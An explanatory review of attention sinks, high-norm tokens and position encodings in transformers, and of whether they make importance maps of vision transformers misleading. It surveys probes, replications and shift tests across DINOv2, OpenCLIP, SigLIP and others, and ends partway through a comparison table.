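# Information stored at fixed positions in transformers, attention sinks, and misleading importance maps

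## What are attention sinks, position encodings and importance maps?

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into a sequence of small pieces. Each layer uses an operation called attention to update every piece with information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it is now standard for both language models and image classifiers.

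In a trained transformer, many pieces of the input often attend to the same one or two positions, such as the first word of a text or a patch of plain sky in a photograph. These positions are called attention sinks, and some of them also seem to hold information about the whole input. Both effects matter when people try to find out what a classifier based its answer on. They usually do this by drawing a map that highlights the important parts of the input, but in a photograph of a dog, the map may well highlight the sky.

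A token is one unit of the input together with the vector the model keeps for it. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images by introducing the Vision Transformer, or ViT. ViT cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector with the same learned linear map. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 tokens.

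### One attention head

Each attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. Take one of them, and let $x_i$ be the current vector of token $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how well the two match, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

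$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ stops the scores from growing with that length. The weight $A_{ij}$ measures how much token $i$ attends to token $j$. The head's output for token $i$ is an average of all the value vectors, weighted by attention.

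The denominator forces each token's weights to sum to one. If a token has scores of 2, 0 and 0 against three others, the first gets about 79% of its attention and the other two share the rest. Subtracting 5 from all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. A head therefore cannot reduce its total attention by scoring every token low, because it must still distribute a total weight of one among them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports this constraint as a widely discussed explanation for sinks.

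Token $i$ receives the product $A_{ij} v_j$ from token $j$, so a large weight on a near-zero value vector adds almost nothing to the output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a sequence has clearly more tokens than the head has dimensions, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output, because some value vectors are linear combinations of others. The base-size ViT easily meets this condition, with 196 patches and 64 dimensions per head.

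The model next multiplies each head's output by one more learned matrix and adds the results to the token's vector:

$$x_i^{\ell+1} = x_i^{\ell} + \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, o_i^{\ell,h}.$$

The equation leaves out a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately and adds its result. It also leaves out normalisation, which most models use to bring the token's vector to a standard size before computing each addition.

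The running vector $x_i$ is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. They also believe that part of the space in one token's stream is often reserved for information about other tokens, which storage at a sink would require.

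### The causal mask and the readout

In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The causal mask enforces this by adding $-\infty$ to the score of every later token, which makes its weight zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so $A_{11} = 1$ in every head. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's vector at every layer thus depends only on its own embedding. It cannot hold a summary of the text that follows, however much attention it attracts. Vision transformers normally have no such mask, so any patch can collect information from the whole picture.

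A classifier has to turn many token vectors into one answer. The original ViT does this with a CLS token, an extra token at the front of the sequence whose starting vector is learned and contains no image content. After the last layer, the classification head takes only the CLS vector as input. If the head is linear, the score for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot x_{\mathrm{CLS}} + b_c$.

The main alternative is to average the final patch vectors, which gives

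$$\text{score}_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_c \cdot x_j .$$

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that using a class (CLS) token and averaging the patch vectors work about equally well. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists CeiT and T2T-ViT as later models that use a class token, and Swin and CPVT as later models that use the average. The choice affects how a strange token can influence the answer. In a CLS model, a patch affects the answer only through attention, either directly from the CLS token or through other patches. In an averaging model, every patch's final vector is part of the average, so an unusually long one can pull the average towards itself.

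### Three ways to encode position

Without a causal mask, shuffling the tokens produces the same attention outputs in the new order. The attention formula has no term for position, so the designer has to supply position information separately, either in the token representations or in the attention scores.

Absolute position encoding puts it in the token. The model adds a vector $p_i$ for position $i$ once, before the first layer:

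$$x_i' = x_i + p_i .$$

Vaswani and colleagues built $p_i$ from sines and cosines of different wavelengths. Pair $t$ of its entries is $\sin(i/10000^{2t/d})$ and $\cos(i/10000^{2t/d})$, where $d$ is the length of the token's vector. They also tried a table of learned vectors and got nearly identical results. ViT uses a learned table. Position and content share the residual stream from the first layer on.

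A learned relative bias leaves the token alone and changes the score. It adds a learned number that depends only on the offset between the two tokens:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + b_{i-j} .$$

T5, the language model introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), learns 32 biases per head. Each bias covers a range of offsets. The ranges widen with distance, and all offsets beyond 128 share one bias. For images, *Swin Transformer* (2021) restricts attention to windows of $M \times M$ patches and learns a table of $(2M-1) \times (2M-1)$ biases, one for each pair of vertical and horizontal offsets. Both models add the bias inside the softmax. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024) prints the formula with the bias outside the softmax, which looks like a slip, since the attention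 weights would then no longer sum to one.

RoPE, or rotary position encoding, also works on the score, but it does so by rotating the queries and keys. It takes the coordinates of each vector in pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. A query at position $n$ turns by the angle $n\theta$ and a key at position $m$ by $m\theta$. If $q$ and $k$ are the two points written as complex numbers, their contribution to the score is

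$$\mathrm{Re}\big[(q\,e^{\mathrm{i}n\theta})(k\,e^{\mathrm{i}m\theta})^{*}\big] = \mathrm{Re}\big[q\,k^{*}\,e^{\mathrm{i}(n-m)\theta}\big].$$

The star denotes complex conjugation, which flips the sign of the key's angle. The two angles are therefore subtracted, and the score depends on the tokens' positions only through the offset $n-m$. For example, moving both tokens ten places along doesn't change the score.

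Each pair has its own $\theta$, with fast rotations separating neighbouring tokens and slow ones separating distant tokens. For images, a common version rotates half of the pairs according to the patch's row and the other half according to its column. Heo and colleagues let the model learn a mixture of row and column, so that it can also represent diagonal directions.

The one-line proof takes $q$ and $k$ as given, but in deeper layers they may already carry traces of absolute position, which the causal mask or the edge of the picture can supply. So a RoPE model can still learn where a token is, even though it has no position vector in the residual stream at the input. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* that absolute encoding enters once, while RoPE acts in every layer. They also note that recent vision models have moved from learned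 absolute vectors to RoPE. RoPE was already the most widely adopted scheme among large language models when Gu and colleagues wrote.

### Measuring a sink

An attention sink is a position that receives far more attention than others across many queries, whatever the reason. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use a similarly neutral definition in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* because they find that some sinks suppress a head's output while others pass a shared component to many tokens. Su and colleagues also require a sink to be uninformative, like a start-of-text marker or a background patch. Their definition fits many known cases, but it assumes that the position holds nothing useful, which should be tested.

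Gu and colleagues measure sinks in two steps. For one head and a text of $T$ tokens, they average the attention that position $k$ receives from every token able to see it:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}.$$

They then count the share of all heads, across $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\big[\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\big].$$

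They set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and typically $T = 64$. If every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first token would receive about 0.07 on average, so the threshold is roughly four times that. They concede that they had no principled reason for choosing exactly 0.3, and say they chose it because it is strict and fairly insensitive to text length. By this measure, the first token is a sink in 99.02% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, and 77.00% of the heads in the older GPT-2 XL.

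Such percentages are not comparable across metrics. Su and colleagues call a token a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds $\tau$ times the average total, with 1000 as an example of $\tau$. The attention weights each token assigns sum to 1, so the average total is always 1. No token can receive a total above 1000 in a text of fewer than 1000 tokens, so with this threshold the rule would find no sinks in the 64-token texts where Gu and colleagues find them in nearly every head. Fesser and colleagues partly avoid the cut-off problem by also reporting the average attention as a continuous measure of sink strength.

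### High-norm tokens and artifacts

"High-norm token" and "artifact" are often used to mean "sink", but they refer to different things. A high-norm token has a much longer residual stream vector than other tokens in the same model. An artifact is a visible anomaly in a picture made from the model's internals. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) distinguished these terms in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, which reproduces the study where Darcet and colleagues first described high-norm patches in vision transformers.

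Baxevanakis and colleagues make two maps of each image. The attention map shows how much the CLS token attends to each patch in the last layer, averaged over heads. The feature map shows the length of each patch's final vector before the last normalisation. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, the two maps are nearly identical, which explains why people conflated the terms. In the next size down, DINOv2-L, the attention map has a dominant bright patch, but that patch's vector is not unusually long.

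The length of a token's vector in the residual stream is also a poor guide to what the token passes on. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector is far longer than average from an early layer onward, but its keys and values are much shorter than average.

For some of their tests, Baxevanakis and colleagues count the 2% of a model's tokens with the largest norms as high-norm. This cutoff selects tokens even in a model with no outliers, so showing that a model has outliers requires looking at the whole distribution of norms.

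### What an importance map claims

An importance map gives each part of the input a score meant to reflect how much that part mattered to the output. Its faithfulness is how well the scores match what the output depends on. *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026), a paper on medical image classification, sorts the common methods by what they estimate. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the class score is to small changes in the input or in an internal layer. Perturbation methods change or remove parts of the input and measure how the prediction changes. Attention methods trace attention weights through the layers, and these weights may reflect how information is routed more than how much it contributes to the answer. Because the methods estimate different things, their maps of the same image can disagree even when the code is correct.

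Many maps for transformers also compute a score for a token deep in the network and display it at the location of that token's original patch. This is valid only if the token still represents that patch. More precisely, according to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the output of attention is a weighted sum of local data provided that each input token contains only local information. In an ordinary transformer, this is true of the first attention layer. After that, every token mixes information from different patches, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the location of an influential final token may not be the region that supplied the evidence.

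Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing between tokens in BERT, a language model without a causal mask. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each internal vector in 408 examples averaging 58 tokens. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of its vector after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. An even split among 58 tokens would give each under 2%, so a token's own input still stands out, and in the last layer it is the largest single contributor for 70% of tokens. These figures come from text and measure sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as the amount of information. Still, they make it hard to treat a token's vector in a late layer as representing only the input at that position.

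In the same study, a learned linear map followed by a nearest-match search among the input's tokens recovered the original token from its last-layer vector 93% of the time, despite the mixing. Most work on stored information relies on a similar technique, the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. The researcher freezes the model, collects its internal vectors and trains a simple linear classifier to predict some property from them. Baxevanakis and colleagues, for instance, test a single token for local information by training linear models to predict a patch's grid position or pixels from it, and for global information by predicting the class of the whole image.

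Mannes and colleagues note that probes show that position can be decoded from a vector, but not where that information came from or whether the model uses it. They therefore pair every probe with an intervention, in which they alter the model's internals and measure what changes.

### Three claims

The worry that sinks spoil importance maps contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

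The first is that the sink or high-norm token sits at the same position in every input. Counting how often it appears at each position across many inputs tests this, as long as "same position" means the same coordinates and not just the same kind of content, such as plain background.

The second is that the token's vector stores information about the rest of the input. Attention weights cannot establish that. A probe can show that the information is present, and an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

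The third claim is that, as a result, importance maps misleadingly give a high score to a region whose own content had little effect on the output. Testing this requires changing the region's content, checking whether the output changes, and then tracing the false score back to the sink.

Any of the three can hold without the others. The first token of a causal language model can be a sink in every text and contain no information about the words after it. A background patch can store a summary of the image but appear in a different place in the next image. An importance map can be wrong for reasons unrelated to sinks, most commonly a noisy gradient.

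## What do the high-norm tokens in vision transformers contain?

DINO, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, became known in 2021 for its clean attention maps. Its CLS token attended mainly to the objects in a picture, and an algorithm called LOST could use the model's internal features to locate objects without labels. Its successor, DINOv2, did well at tasks such as estimating depth but worked badly with LOST. LOST's developers had reported that, with DINO, the algorithm correctly located objects in 61.9% of images in one standard set of photographs. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) got only 35.3% on the same set with a DINOv2 model they had trained, and they traced the problem to a small number of strange patches.

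The attention maps of DINOv2 had isolated bright spots, often in plain background. Similar spots appeared in OpenCLIP, which learns from images with captions, and in DeiT3, which learns from labelled images, so the original DINO, which lacked them, was the exception. The bright patches also had final vectors about ten times as long as the others. In DINOv2-G, the largest version, the vectors' lengths, or norms, fall into two separate groups. Most are below 100, while 2.37% are above 150, the cutoff that Darcet and colleagues picked by hand for calling a token high-norm.

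These tokens emerge around layer 15 of the model's 40 layers, and only after about a third of training. Of the six sizes of DINOv2 that the team compared, only the three largest had them. The patches that later became high-norm were unusually similar to their four neighbours, as a patch of clear sky would be. The team measured this similarity right after the model had turned the patches into vectors, before attention could mix them.

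Darcet and colleagues hypothesised that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. Overwriting one patch of sky loses little information, because the patches around it look much the same. The team proposed registers as a better place to handle global information. Masked autoencoders, which learn only by filling in hidden patches, offer some support for the hypothesis. Their training doesn't require a summary of the image, and the team found no artifacts in them. But the original DINO does learn such a summary and has no artifacts either, so the training objective can't be the whole explanation.

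### Three tests on a single token

Darcet and colleagues tested their hypothesis on DINOv2-G with the single-token probes described above, which predict a patch's position in the grid, its pixels and the class of the whole image. If a probe can't recover the position the model encoded at the input, later layers have either removed it or put it in a form that a linear model can't read.

No single test would be enough to show that the model had replaced local content with global content. A token full of noise would also fail the position and pixel tests, and a token that held more information of every kind than the others would do well on every test. If the model had made this replacement, we would expect poor position and pixel scores together with a good class score.

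The results fit that pattern. The position probe was right for 41.7% of ordinary patches and 22.8% of high-norm ones. From ordinary to high-norm patches, its average error rose from 0.79 to 5.09 grid cells, and the pixel error rose from 18.4 to 25.2. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy was 69.0% from a high-norm token and 65.8% from an ordinary patch. The gap was far larger on some collections with finely divided classes, such as types of aircraft, where accuracy was 79.1% from a high-norm token, 17.1% from an ordinary patch and 87.3% from the CLS token.

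High-norm tokens' lead over ordinary patches is more striking because they tend to sit on background, where one would expect the least information about the class. But classifying an ImageNet image from one ordinary patch is still right 65.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, so ordinary patches also carry a good deal of information about the whole image. One would expect this from the mixing between tokens that Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT.

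### The 2026 replication

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated these tests on DINOv2-G and extended them to three smaller models. In each model, they counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm. DINOv2-S, the small version, has no real outliers, so it serves as a comparison. The class scores below are for ImageNet, and lower pixel error is better.

| Model | Position accuracy: ordinary | Position accuracy: high-norm | Pixel error: ordinary | Pixel error: high-norm | Class accuracy: ordinary | Class accuracy: high-norm | Class accuracy: CLS |
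|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% | 7.6% | 337 | 926 | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 801 | 1,506 | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 573 | 984 | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% | 19.2% | 383 | 522 | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |

The original finding holds up well in DINOv2-G. Classifying the image from a single high-norm token is 68.3% accurate, compared with 50.0% from an ordinary patch, but predicting the token's position is only 7.6% accurate, compared with 45.5%. High-norm tokens have a classification advantage of about ten points in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, but only 1.4 points in DINOv2-S, as the hypothesis predicts for a model without outliers. High-norm tokens are also linked to redundant background in DINOv2-G, DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, but Swin and PVT, which process images in stages of decreasing resolution, behave differently.

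The evidence on position is much weaker outside DINOv2-G. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that high-norm tokens also do worse than ordinary ones in the smaller models. But in their own figures for OpenCLIP-B, high-norm tokens have the higher accuracy, 8.2% against 6.8%, and they say they prioritise accuracy over the average distance between the guessed and true positions. By distance, OpenCLIP-B's high-norm tokens do worse, at 6.38 grid cells against 3.87. Always guessing the centre of the picture would give 5.35. A probe could produce this combination by guessing a few common positions, getting some exactly right and missing the rest by a long way. In DeiT3-M the accuracies are nearly equal, and the high-norm tokens do slightly better on distance.

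The way they trained the local probes may also be a problem. They seem to have fitted one probe to all tokens and then scored the two groups separately. If so, 98% of the training tokens were ordinary, and the probe may do badly on high-norm tokens partly because it was trained on so few of them. The classification test doesn't have this weakness, because it used a balanced set.

An experiment that doesn't rely on a probe also supports the view that high-norm tokens lose local content. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that a small set of neurons creates these tokens, and that editing the neurons could move the tokens to any chosen patch. They tested this on photographs with a misleading word written over the object, which often cause the image model CLIP to name the word instead of the object. The unaltered model made this mistake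 50.5% of the time. The rate fell to 7.5% when they moved the high-norm tokens onto the text, compared with 7.6% when they painted over the text in the image.

The same team also repeated the one-token classification test on DINOv2-L, one size smaller than the G model in the replication. Classifying ImageNet pictures from a high-norm token gave 84.5% accuracy, close to the 85.6% from the CLS token and well above the 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the picture. A central patch is a harder comparison than a random one because it often shows the object.

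### Model size and attention maps

Two parts of the original account did not generalise. The first is the claim that high-norm tokens come with models of more than 300 million parameters. Baxevanakis and colleagues found these tokens in smaller models too, and OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) also reports them in the small version of DeiT3.

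OpenCLIP-B is the better counterexample because its token norms form two distinct groups. In the small DeiT3, according to Baxevanakis and colleagues, they form a single group with a long tail, so the number of high-norm tokens depends on the chosen cutoff. Darcet and colleagues based their model-size threshold on DINOv2 alone, but they had also seen outliers in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT3 models and suggested that the training method mattered too.

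The other is the assumption that a bright spot in an attention map is a high-norm token. This is false for DINOv2-L, as described above. Baxevanakis and colleagues looked for an explanation in the last layer and found no consistent pattern across models. Some tokens in DINOv2-L have unusually long keys but unusually short queries and values, and only a few of them end up with long final vectors. In OpenCLIP-B, the tokens with long final vectors have short queries, keys and values. Finding which patches draw attention therefore requires measuring attention, because it can't be inferred from the lengths of the final vectors.

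Global content may not be confined to high-norm tokens either. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch whose final vector is most similar to the CLS token lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in only 45.3% of images for DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, compared with 71.1% for a convolutional network trained with the same method, where the average of all positions stands in for the CLS token. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are not the root cause of the artifacts, and that models spread information about the object into the background more generally. Similarity to the CLS token is only indirect evidence of what a patch contains, but the result is a good reason not to treat the top 2% of patches by norm as the only unusual ones.

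### Do these vectors depend on the image?

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about DINOv2-G, that its high-norm tokens "primarily contain no input information". Across 500 images, the average length was 434 for high-norm tokens and 58 for ordinary ones. The high-norm tokens within an image pointed in almost the same direction, on average 3.1 degrees apart, compared with 72.8 degrees for patches in general. When Wang and colleagues averaged the high-norm tokens of each image and compared these averages between images, the typical angle was still only 5.5 degrees. They could also predict the shared direction in the later layers from the model's weights alone.

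That conclusion is too strong. A token that was the same in every image could not classify images at all, let alone with 68% accuracy. And a small angle leaves more room for information than it seems to. Two vectors of length $r$ at an angle $\theta$ differ by a vector of length

$$2r\sin(\theta/2) = 2 \times 434 \times \sin(2.75^\circ) \approx 42,$$

which is not much shorter than the whole vector of an ordinary token.

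*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) explains how the two findings fit together. It studies the version of DINOv2-G with registers, where one register has by far the longest vector. That register's average cosine similarity between images is 0.9989, so it too looks like a constant. But a few enormous coordinates dominate that number. Normalisation shrinks them before the next attention layer, and the matrices that compute keys and values can discard them and use the rest of the vector, as can a linear probe. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) makes the related point that a reversible linear transformation of the features does not affect whether a linear model can predict position from them, but can completely change how similar two tokens look.

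### What kind of global information?

The class of the image is only one kind of global information. Most detailed work on other kinds is on registers, which seem to take over the role of high-norm patches. On the aircraft test, Darcet and colleagues got 73.3% from a high-norm patch in a model without registers and 71.1% from the register in a model with one.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) breaks DINOv2's vectors into learned concepts and describes a group active only in registers. These correspond to lighting, motion blur and artistic style rather than to objects or their parts. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) found something similar in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*. A linear probe could explain 73.5% of the variance in images' mean colour from the average patch vector, and 82.0% when they added four registers. A decoder they trained to redraw images from the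 registers alone recovered some of the colour and texture but lost much of the detail of the objects.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail et al., 2026) argues that high-norm patches, unlike registers, mostly hold texture and background structure. It also reports that removing the most active features of these patches barely changes the model's output. But the study used DINOv2-S, where the highest-norm tokens are not true outliers, so this is weak evidence about the high-norm tokens in DINOv2-G.

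### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe does not show that the transformer uses the information the probe reads. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't read. Drexlin and colleagues describe their colour results as measuring what their probe can access, not the total information in the vectors.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that replaced every register vector in DINOv2-G, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This erased everything the registers held about the particular image, yet ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%. The classifier evidently didn't need that information from the registers, even if a probe could have read it there. High-norm patches need a separate test. Fesser and colleagues ran one by altering the value vectors of sinks in pretrained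 vision transformers and measuring how the final patch vectors changed.

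## Do these tokens sit in the same place in every input?

In causal language models, the sink is usually the first token, whatever the text. Vision transformers normally have no causal mask, so the attention rule favours no position. A sink's location could depend on what the picture shows. If a patch of plain sky becomes the sink, for example, it may be in the top left of one photograph and at the right-hand edge of the next. The location could instead depend only on the cell in the grid, so that the third patch of the second row, say, is a sink in every picture.

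After reading twenty importance maps, most people will notice a bright spot that is always at the same grid position. If the spot's position depends on the input's content instead, it moves from map to map and is easier to mistake for evidence of importance.

### Averaging and shifting

A cheap test can tell the two apart. Let $a_j(x)$ be the attention that cell $j$ receives in input $x$, or the length of that cell's vector. Average it over $N$ unrelated inputs:

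$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_j(x_n).$$

When attention is averaged over many inputs, a sink at a fixed grid position remains visible, while sinks that follow the content fade because they land on different cells. A few extreme inputs can dominate an average, so it also helps to count the share of inputs in which each cell stands out.

Averaging over many images does not by itself show that sinks sit at fixed positions. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so plain background is more common near the edges, and sinks that land there because of the image's content can also brighten the border of the average. *Objects as Addresses* (2026), a study of how vision transformers distinguish objects of the same kind, warns of a similar problem with averaging keys by position, since content that often appears in one part of the image also affects the average.

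The next step is therefore to move the content. Shift the picture by $\Delta$ cells to get $x^{\Delta}$, and compare the maps:

$$\text{content-set: } a_{j+\Delta}(x^{\Delta}) \approx a_j(x), \qquad \text{grid-set: } a_j(x^{\Delta}) \approx a_j(x).$$

Shifting the image by a whole number of patches is best because the model then divides the content the same way. Cropping the original and shifted versions from a larger image avoids a blank strip along one side, where a sink could form.

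*Objects as Addresses* includes a small experiment of this kind, though on ordinary attention rather than sinks. The researchers pasted two pixel-identical zebras onto one background and computed the average location that each zebra's patches attended to in DINOv2. When they moved one zebra, its location moved too, while the other zebra's barely changed. But in the DINOv2 head they studied most closely, the average key varied smoothly across the grid, and a quadratic function of row and column captured 91% of that variation. Attention can therefore follow the content even in a head whose keys carry a fixed spatial pattern, which is a good reason to run both halves of the test.

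### Sinks that follow the background

OpenCLIP-B/16 is the clearest case of a model in which the image's content determines where high-norm tokens appear. The earlier finding that these tokens favour patches resembling their neighbours already suggested this, and Jiang and colleagues add a mechanism. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the high norms appeared after the feed-forward network of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the high-norm tokens. These neurons were active at every high-norm patch, wherever it was, so they don't encode a particular position. To move a high-norm token, the team copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set that neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then acquired both the high norm and the attention from the CLS token. The team reports similar findings for DINOv2-L.

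*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in CLIP and DINOv2-L, other suitable tokens become high-norm when the original high-norm tokens are removed. No single patch therefore seems indispensable, and the image apparently determines which patches can become high-norm.

The probe results from DINOv2-G are also evidence against a single fixed cell. If the model's high-norm tokens always fell in one cell, a probe could learn to predict that cell for every very long vector and be right nearly every time. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 7.6%. Wang and colleagues found that these tokens point in almost the same direction in every image, but the same vector can appear in different places.

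Sinks can vary by layer and by head. Fesser and colleagues tracked which token drew the most attention in DINOv2-L, DINOv2-G and OpenCLIP-L. The CLS token did so less often in the deeper layers, where patches replaced it as sinks. The CLS token has a fixed position in the sequence but doesn't correspond to any part of the image, so a sink there can't create a bright spot on an attention map of the patches. In DINOv2-L, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of inputs, while neighboring heads never had one.

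### Fixed cells in SigLIP

SigLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures with captions, behaves quite differently. The robotics paper *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entry to the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which robots carry out household tasks in simulation. A SigLIP encoder processes the images from the robot's three cameras. To understand the robot's failures, the team drew maps of how the tokens that produce its movements attended to these images.

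The maps were nearly useless because the same handful of cells stood out whichever camera a picture came from and whatever it showed. When the team averaged the maps within each episode, the averages correlated at 0.97. The 12 cells with the most attention received 31.9% of all attention to the images. SigLIP cuts each camera's picture into 256 patches, so an even spread would have given 12 cells less than 5%. The cell at grid position (12,1) alone received up to 29% of the attention to the right wrist camera.

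This was effectively a shift test, because the robot drives around and moves its arms, which constantly shifts the content across the grid. The gripper may well appear in the same corner of every wrist camera frame, and that alone could produce a fixed bright spot. But the same cells were also bright for the head camera, which has a different view.

Larchenko and colleagues traced the cells to SigLIP's position embeddings, the learned vectors that it adds to the patches at the input. The vector for cell (12,1) had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22, and most of that length was in one coordinate. After they edited the position embeddings of the hottest cells, the maps followed objects and grippers. But they had also added several kinds of extra token and did not test the changes separately, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that the position embeddings were the cause.

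Other work on SigLIP supports that explanation. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) averaged SigLIP's attention over 100 videos in *Tango*, a paper on speeding up video models by discarding unimportant patches. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, patch 28 had an average attention rank of 1.28 (standard deviation 0.67), so it was nearly always the most attended patch. The sinks were around the corners of the frame. In one example the team traced step by step, the unusual tokens appeared as soon as the model added the position embeddings, before any attention. After the first layer, the largest coordinate of a sink token was 212.5, compared with 5.9 for a normal token. Yin and colleagues contrast this with OpenCLIP, where Jiang's team found neurons that create high-norm tokens several layers in.

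In *Speed-up of Vision Transformer Models by Attention-aware Token Filtering*, Naruko and Akutsu (2025) measured the share of images in which each cell received more attention than the average cell in the first layer. In SigLIP, some regions received above-average attention in almost every image. The pattern was weaker in the original ViT-B/16, where it appeared in the corners, and in DeiT, a model trained on labelled images, where it appeared along the edges.

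Naruko and Akutsu used SigLIP to find photographs from the text visible in them, keeping only the patches that contained text plus the fixed cells. Average recall, the share of searches that found the right image, was 92.6%. Without the fixed cells it fell to 62.9%, even though they added only 178 patches per image to the 1,012 that contained text. The experiment lacks an obvious control, adding back 178 random background patches instead, so it's unclear whether SigLIP needs these particular cells or just some background.

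The studies disagree about the deeper layers. In the examples that Naruko and Akutsu show from SigLIP's last layer, the most attended regions vary from image to image, whereas the robot's fixed cells were still present in the encoder's output. The cells also differ between versions of SigLIP, as expected if each version learns its own position table, so a claim that the same cell recurs in every image applies only to one trained model.

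### Position embeddings as the cause

The idea that position embeddings produce fixed patterns goes back at least to *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024). Yang, Luo and colleagues studied grid-like patterns that spoil pictures of a model's final vectors. They found these patterns in small and base-size models that had no extremely long vectors, so the patterns are a broader category than high-norm tokens or sinks.

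They had three pieces of evidence. When they gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, leaving only the position embeddings, the output showed much the same pattern as for a real photograph. A DINOv2 model that they trained without position embeddings didn't have the pattern. In a video whose frames differed a great deal, the pattern stayed in roughly the same place.

The zero-input experiment shows that position embeddings can produce the pattern without image content, but not how much they contribute when there is content. A blank image is uniform, so a process that selects redundant background has no differences in content to use, and small differences in position could decide which tokens it selects.

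Yang and colleagues tried to measure that by splitting the model's output into three parts:

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{\mathrm{pos}}) + h(x, E_{\mathrm{pos}}).$$

Here $E_{\mathrm{pos}}$ stands for the position embeddings, $f$ depends only on the content, $g$ only on position, and $h$ covers whatever depends on both. To separate these terms, the team resized, cropped and flipped each image many times. Their algorithm applied the shifting test by tying $f$ to locations in the original picture and $g$ to cells of the grid, so whatever moved with the picture went into $f$ and whatever stayed put went into $g$.

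They then measured how strongly each part depended on the patch's coordinates, on a scale from 0 to 1. For DINOv2, the score was 0.44 for the raw output, 0.54 for the fixed part and 0.22 for the content part. DeiT-III's raw output scored 0.34 and CLIP's only 0.11, so fixed patterns are evidently much weaker in some models than in others.

### Comparing model families

*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* compares several families with one measure. It adds up the attention that each token receives, $c_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$, and divides the largest total by the median:

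$$r = \frac{\max_j c_j}{\mathrm{median}_j\, c_j}.$$

| Model | Where the strongest sinks are | Highest $r$ | What determines the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (base size) | Four patches in the top left corner | 292 | Grid |
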